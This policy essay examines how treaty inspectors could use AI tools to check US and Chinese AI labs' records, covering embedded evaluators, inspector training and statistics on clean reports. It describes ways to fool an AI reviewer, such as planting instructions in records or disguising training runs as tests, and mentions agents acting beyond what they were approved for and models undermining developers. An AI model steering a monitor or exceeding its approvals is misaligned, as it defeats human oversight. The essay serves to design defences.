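Planted test records can show how well the tool resists misleading wording and steering text if the people who write them try hard to defeat it. NIST recommends that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it, because many defences look strong until someone tries an attack their designers had not foreseen. The two governments could each appoint a team to write such test records before they approve the tool. But neither team would have much reason to reveal its best method, because its own government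 might want to use that method later.

A second tool helps most when it works on different principles. Models tend to share errors, and CAISI reports that some attacks also transfer from one model to another. An attack that worked on a resistant model was especially likely to work on a less resistant one, but not the reverse. A second model that is easier to steer than the first would therefore add little protection, even if it were good at finding ordinary violations. NIST similarly notes that AI filters may fail on the same text as the model they protect. Older software that scores documents by their words doesn't follow instructions, so instructions hidden in the records can't steer it, though a lab could still choose words that it scores as irrelevant.

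Prompt injection doesn't work on people, and an instruction to an AI reviewer would look very strange to a human reading an approval ticket. If 200 of a million records contained such an instruction, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 45% chance of including at least one. A lab might consider that too great a risk, since even one would be much harder to explain than a vague message.

| Defence | Records left out | Records buried in bulk | Innocent wording | Steering text |
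|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors choose the records | Helps if they choose from a list the lab doesn't control | Helps, especially if they sample by computing power | No help | No help |
| The tool has no power to act | No help | No help | No help | Prevents leaks and damage, but not missed flags |
| Planted test records | No help | Show whether false flags hide real ones | Measure how often it works | Measure how often known attacks work |
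| A second, differently built tool | No help | Little help | Some help | Helps if the same text doesn't affect both |
| Random human reading | No help | Weak if the lab pads the records | Some help, though people can be fooled too | Good if such text is common |

Only the first defence addresses missing records, and it depends on a source outside the lab's control. Inspectors could use the computing data as that source. They could also note the names of a few jobs they happen to see on screens during a visit, and later check that the lab handed over the records of those jobs.

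### A training run under another name

Suppose a person must approve every large training run, and a lab runs 400 large jobs in a month. It lists 60 as training runs, each with a valid approval number, and 340 as other work, such as testing existing models or serving customers. One of those 340 is an unapproved training run that the lab has listed as a test.

A program that matches approval numbers to training runs would find nothing wrong, because all 60 match. If the ticket, the job's name and the staff messages all described a test, the AI reviewer would probably do no better, and neither would a second AI reviewer reading the same descriptions. Limiting the tool's powers would make no difference. If people examined 40 of the 340 jobs at random, they would have a 12% chance of picking the disguised one. If the lab did this every month, they would have about a 78% chance of catching it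 at least once in a year.

The best defence is for inspectors to choose jobs from the computing data and ignore the lab's labels. Training usually produces a regular pattern of traffic between chips and ends with a new set of weights, while testing a model normally does neither. An ordinary program could pick out the jobs whose chip use didn't match their description, and the wording of a ticket couldn't influence it because it would read only measurements. If it picked out 30 jobs, examining them at two hours each would take engineers 60 hours.

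As a supporting check, the two sides could stage a few mislabelled runs beforehand and see whether the program detects them from their records. The program might miss training that a lab had disguised as other work, though disguising it would probably make the training somewhat less efficient. It would also miss any run on chips that the lab had never declared.

A mismatch would not prove deception, because engineers also mislabel jobs for ordinary reasons. An engineer may label a training run as a test because the queue for tests is shorter, or may copy the settings from an old job and forget to change the name. The inspectors would have to ask the engineer what the run was for, and then look for the weights it produced.

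## What must human inspectors still know and decide?

Suppose the engineer says that the mislabelled job really was a test, which ran longer than she expected. To judge that answer, an inspector must have trained a model. Such an inspector would ask which model the engineer was testing, on what questions, and why the job kept saving new weights. An AI reviewer could suggest these questions, but a person has to notice when the answers are inconsistent and decide what to tell the government that sent the inspectors.

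### What an inspector has to be able to do

The rarest skill is probably telling routine tuning from research that an agent directs. Before a large training run, engineers usually use small models to try many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. An engineer might list forty learning rates and let an agent try them all overnight, which most treaties would presumably allow. If the agent looks at the first ten results, decides that the learning rate hardly matters, and writes a new way of scoring the model's answers instead, it has chosen a research direction. Many cases would fall in between, such as an agent that adds ten settings to the engineer's list. An inspector with research experience could ask the engineer what result she expected and what would have made her stop. If the idea first appears in the agent's transcript and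 the engineer can't explain why it was worth trying, the agent probably chose it.

Inspectors also have to question the AI reviewer's findings, even when they are fluently written. Suppose it reports that people supervised a project normally. An inspector can ask it for the best evidence that they didn't, or run it again on a copy of the records with the names of the engineer and the AI agent swapped. If it still finds the supervision normal, its finding depended little on who did what. These checks take little programming.

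Human inspectors have to check the tool's citations against the raw records. A simple program can confirm that a quoted line exists, but it can't determine whether the line supports the claim. In the OpenAI investigation, the AI reviewer cited an approval that had come from other agents in the attack. At five minutes per citation, a report with 200 flags and three citations per flag would take 50 hours to check. Two people could do that in a few days, provided the report isn't too long.

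Someone who knows how a lab works will notice missing data more easily. Job numbers usually run in order, so a jump from 48,210 to 48,390 means that about 180 jobs are missing from the records. If engineers tested a new model in March, the records should include an earlier training run for it. The IAEA relies on the same kind of comparison. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency's analysts compare what a state declares with what inspectors collect and with outside information, such as news reports and trade data.

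Few people could do all of this, so a team would need a research engineer, someone who has run a large computing cluster, a statistician, an experienced interviewer, and people who can read technical slang in the lab's language.

### How existing inspectorates recruit and train

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors. New inspectors take a 12-week course, which ten people completed in December 2021 (OPCW, 2021). Another 11 finished initial training in the year covered by OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Inspectors then take specialised courses, some of which would suit an AI inspectorate with few changes.

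| OPCW training, 2024–25 | People trained | A possible equivalent for AI inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Handling toxic chemicals | 25, over two courses | Training small models and running agents |
| Certification in chemical analysis | 5 | Sampling records and measuring a tool's recall |
| Realistic scenarios with live chemical agents | 13 | A mock inspection of real records with staged violations |
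| Investigative interviews | Not given | Interviewing engineers |
| Diplomatic negotiation | 18 | The same course |

The negotiation course would be useful because an inspector may need to persuade a reluctant official to open a room or a file without causing a diplomatic incident.

The IAEA's introductory course for inspectors consists of three months of intensive training and an exam, according to IAEA Bulletin (2010). At the end of 2008, the agency had 246 approved inspectors in its operations divisions and could call on 108 other professional staff, according to IAEA training slides. They carried out 2,036 inspections that year, about six for each person available, though an inspection often needs more than one person. The agency recruits in groups, one of which was due to start training in February or March 2025, according to an IAEA vacancy notice. Since 1983, it has also run a traineeship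 for young professionals, mainly from countries with little or no nuclear industry. The traineeship lasts ten months, according to the IAEA. An international AI inspectorate would need something similar if it wanted inspectors who were neither American nor Chinese, because most countries have no leading AI lab where people could learn the work.

Three months is long enough to teach chemists or nuclear engineers a treaty and its instruments, but far too short to turn a diplomat into a research engineer. What AI inspectors need to know is also less settled than chemistry. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less accurate as the systems grow more complex.

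An AI inspectorate would therefore have to hire people from the labs or people the labs would like to hire. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors at $700,000 each would cost $70 million a year, which isn't much for a government. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Persuading an international organisation to pay an inspector several times as much as its director may be harder than finding the money.

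Another difficulty is how long inspectors should serve. OPCW inspectors can normally stay for no more than seven years, so an inspectorate of 100 must replace at least 14 a year on average. The OPCW reports that the limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, which it says has noticeably improved its work. For AI, seven years might be too long. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely hold. An inspector who left a lab five years ago might not recognise how its engineers work today. Shorter terms would keep inspectors' knowledge more current, but more inspectors would be thinking about their next job during inspections, and that job would quite possibly be at a lab.

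The treaty's membership also affects who the inspectors would be. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that countries in two-party treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. The United States and China would probably do the same if they signed a treaty with each other. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked that no banned missiles left in its trucks. They didn't need to be missile designers to do this, but American inspectors at a Chinese lab would need to understand its research, and the best qualified would come from its American competitors.

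### Outside evaluators inside the labs

American AI companies have voluntarily begun trying a similar arrangement. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access comparable to an employee's, so they could check whether the company followed its own safety commitments. He compared these evaluators, now called embedded evaluators, to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day.

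The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, called for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies. It also called for each company to admit several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differed. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months.

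The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, which is the kind of connection the letter warned against. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

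Since then, both companies have signed agreements, on rather different terms.

| Company and evaluator | Who and for how long | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, with offices and company computers | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
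| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with a possible second stage in 2027 | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI and METR | An assessment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers who study the inside of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

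Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR agreement on 15 October. The company can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in a few agreed categories, and METR may object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Treaty inspectors could work under a similar rule, though their own government would want more information than METR's colleagues receive.

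OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) mainly criticizes OpenAI's power, in many cases, to approve the members of each team and choose whom they interview. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that brief projects without access to the company's internal chat fall well short of Altman's promise. Checking whether a lab follows its own safety rules would be a treaty inspector's whole job, but thezvi adds that none of the four evaluators will do this at OpenAI.

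One of Apollo's terms would cause particular trouble in an inspection. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. A lab under a treaty could refuse to confirm every awkward answer, so inspectors would have to find a record that supports each one.

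Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer at any lab would probably think about them before answering an inspector's question. A treaty would need to forbid labs from punishing staff for what they tell inspectors, but this ban would be hard to enforce in another country.

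The evaluators' own ties to the labs are another concern. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. This is a fair standard, but applying it strictly could leave few candidates in a field where many experts have worked, studied or lived together. Inspectors from a rival state would have fewer such ties to the lab they inspected, but they might still have friends, shares or job offers at its competitors, which would worry a Chinese lab.

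In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people are not enough. He points out that people with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee does, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. But in October, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had discovered several new weaknesses. Two skilled people can therefore show that something is wrong in less than a month, though it would take far more people to show that nothing is wrong.

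Inspectors would also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An inspectorate that held two countries' research records would attract more determined attackers.

### How readily people accept what the tool tells them

A qualified inspector may still believe a wrong answer from the tool. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested the same risk in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from a language model. Half of the doctors received only correct suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first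 group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School ran three larger experiments, published in 2026, with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered reasoning questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could ask a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. Those with the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their performance but did not remove the effect.

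A 2025 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues is closer to the routine work of reviewing flags. Its 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they marked accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark errors. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did.

None of these participants was a trained inspector with a reason to suspect the other side. Inspectors might do better, though they might also do worse late on the third day of a visit, with 300 flags left to check. The last experiment suggests making it as easy to reject the tool's summary as to accept it. If an inspector has to write a page to disagree but only click once to agree, everyone will be more inclined to agree.

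An inspectorate could also measure how often its inspectors accept the tool's summaries without checking them. Before a visit, a supervisor could mix 40 false summaries, each citing a record that doesn't support it, with the tool's real ones and count how many each inspector rejects. An inspector who accepted 15 would need more training or fewer flags to review per day. The supervisor would have to remove the false summaries before anyone wrote the report.

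Inspectors can be too suspicious of AI tools. In the opioid document review, contract lawyers rejected about a third of the relevant documents that the software had correctly found. An inspector who has heard too much about AI mistakes could easily do the same. Tests for inspectors should therefore also include accurate summaries that look doubtful.

### Why a clean report is weaker than an accusation

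If the tool flags a forbidden training run, inspectors can open the records, find the job in the computing data and question the engineer. Any accusation then depends on that evidence, so they could defend it even if somebody later showed that the tool was unreliable.

A finding of "no violation" covers records that nobody read, so it still depends on the tool's recall, the share of relevant records it finds. Inspectors can measure recall only roughly, using planted records and samples.

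Suppose that, before an inspection, a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab is breaking the treaty. If there is a breach, the inspection has a 60% chance of finding it, and it never accuses an honest lab. Out of 100 such inspections, 20 would involve a breach. Inspectors would find 12 of these and miss 8. The other 80 labs would be honest, so 88 labs would get a clean report, 8 of them wrongly:

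8 / (8 + 80) = about 9%

The inspection has roughly halved the government's suspicion. The result depends heavily on how suspicious the government was at the start.

| Chance of a breach before the inspection | After a clean report, if inspections find 30% of breaches | If they find 60% | If they find 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

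Two governments could read the same clean report and reasonably disagree about it. If inspections found 60% of breaches, a government that initially put the chance of cheating at 5% would consider the matter settled, while one that started at 50% would still put it above 25%.

The 60% is the chance of finding a breach, which differs from the tool's recall on single records. This chance can be higher than the recall, because one breach may leave several records. It can also be much lower, because a lab may keep some breaches out of the records. If inspectors find 60% of the breaches that leave records, but half of all breaches leave none, they find only 30% of all breaches, and the remaining suspicion in the example is about 15% instead of 9%.

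A second clean inspection would lower the probability of a breach from 9% to about 4% if it had an independent 60% chance of finding one. The probability would fall much less if the second inspection used the same tool and instructions and had the same blind spots. A government with a limited number of visits should therefore change something each time, such as the model, the sampling method or the inspectors.

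False alarms matter less to this calculation because inspectors could rule out most of them by reading the records. If nobody checked, and the tool wrongly flagged 5% of honest labs, a flagged lab would have a 75% chance of being in breach, which is far too low to justify an accusation.

Inspectors who find no violations should report only what they checked, rather than conclude that "the lab complied." IAEA recruiters describe the agency's task as ensuring that a state has not diverted declared nuclear material and that there are "no indications" of undeclared activities. The second claim is narrower because it covers only what inspectors could see. An AI inspectorate could state how many records it searched, how many planted violations of each kind the tool found, and which systems the lab kept closed, so that readers can judge how much to trust a clean result.

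Apollo Research already uses a method that would suit an inspection report. Under its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use. Its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. A lab under a treaty could likewise claim that a person had approved every run above the threshold, and inspectors could report that claim as "confirmed", "disproved" or "unable to test" instead of giving a single verdict on the lab.

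### How courts, auditors and treaty bodies use machine analysis

American judges are considering when a court should accept a machine's conclusion without an expert witness to explain it. Under a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, the conclusion would have to meet the same standard as expert testimony. It would need to rest on enough facts and come from a reliable method that was reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments, so a court could accept a thermometer's reading fairly easily. It would need much more support to accept a language model's judgment that an agent lacked approval. The judiciary's advisory committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Several other bodies, including the Supreme Court, would have to approve it, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

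Auditors face a problem similar to the inspectors', since they use software to search a company's accounts for suspicious entries. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, adopted rules on "technology-assisted analysis" for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors must investigate the items the software flags and decide whether they show an error in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls. They must also evaluate whether electronic information from the company is reliable. The auditor still signs the audit opinion and is responsible for it.

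The IAEA already uses AI in this limited way. Its Open Source Information System collects news, scientific articles and other public material twice a day. According to Krawec, an AI model ranks each item by how relevant it seems, and an analyst must then confirm or discard it and correct any wrong labels. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on this. They can check every item because the total is small. At an AI lab, people could check every flag but not every record, so requiring human confirmation would protect the lab from false accusations but do little to catch violations the AI missed.

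For the Biological Weapons Convention, the article in Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that AI should support the people who judge compliance but never judge it itself. It would produce leads that help governments decide when to ask questions. The main reason is that states are unlikely to accept a verdict from a system that can't explain itself. Someone also has to be responsible for an accusation, because if it is wrong, the accused government will want to know who made it and would not be satisfied to hear that a model flagged it.

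Even if the tool were very accurate, people would still have to decide whether a case like run 32, in which an agent used leftover approvals for a new purpose, breaks the rule or only reveals a gap in it. They would also have to decide whether the engineer's explanation is believable, and whether a small violation deserves a private warning or a formal complaint. Inspectors may disagree on these questions, and their report should also give the minority's reasons, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends for evaluators.

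### The case for automated findings

One good argument for giving the tool more authority than this is speed. A forbidden training run might take six weeks, so inspectors who needed three months to reach a finding would reach it only after the run had ended. A program that compared jobs with approvals every night could raise the alarm while the run was still going.

An AI tool could also be more consistent than human inspectors. The people who reviewed the opioid documents often disagreed about which ones were relevant, and inspectors from rival states would have more reason to disagree. A frozen tool could apply the same instructions to an American lab and a Chinese one, and both sides could rerun it to check. It also couldn't be influenced by the offer of a later job. But it would repeat any mistake at every lab it reviewed, while human errors vary more.

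Labs might also prefer AI review because it would expose fewer of their secrets to people. If a tool searches a million records and inspectors read only the 500 it flags, they see 0.05% of them. If the tool reported only that seven runs lacked approval numbers, inspectors might not need to read any records.

The strongest argument for triggering inspections automatically may be that governments are reluctant to accuse each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. The OPCW reports that no member has done so since the convention took effect in 1997, although the OPCW has carried out other investigations, including in Syria. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use this right when the suspected violator has a powerful friend. They propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an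 inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation first.

In a treaty between the United States and China, the suspected violator would be a powerful state, and it could dispute an automatic trigger as easily as an accusation. But a trigger would at least make the request for an inspection routine. False alarms would have to be rare. If a lab runs 400 large jobs a month and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, it would trigger 48 inspections a year at that lab alone. It would be more practical to send the lab a written question after each of the first few alarms, and to inspect only if the lab didn't answer.

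Automatic findings are easiest to justify for rules that an ordinary program can check. A treaty could treat a large run without an approval number as a breach as soon as the program finds it, subject to appeal, much as a speed camera issues a fine. An automatic finding is riskier when the question is whether an engineer really made the decision she signed for, because most of the time saved would come from not talking to her. Accepting an automatic finding that a lab had complied would be riskier still, because a cheating lab could work towards that result in advance, while an honest lab has little need of it.
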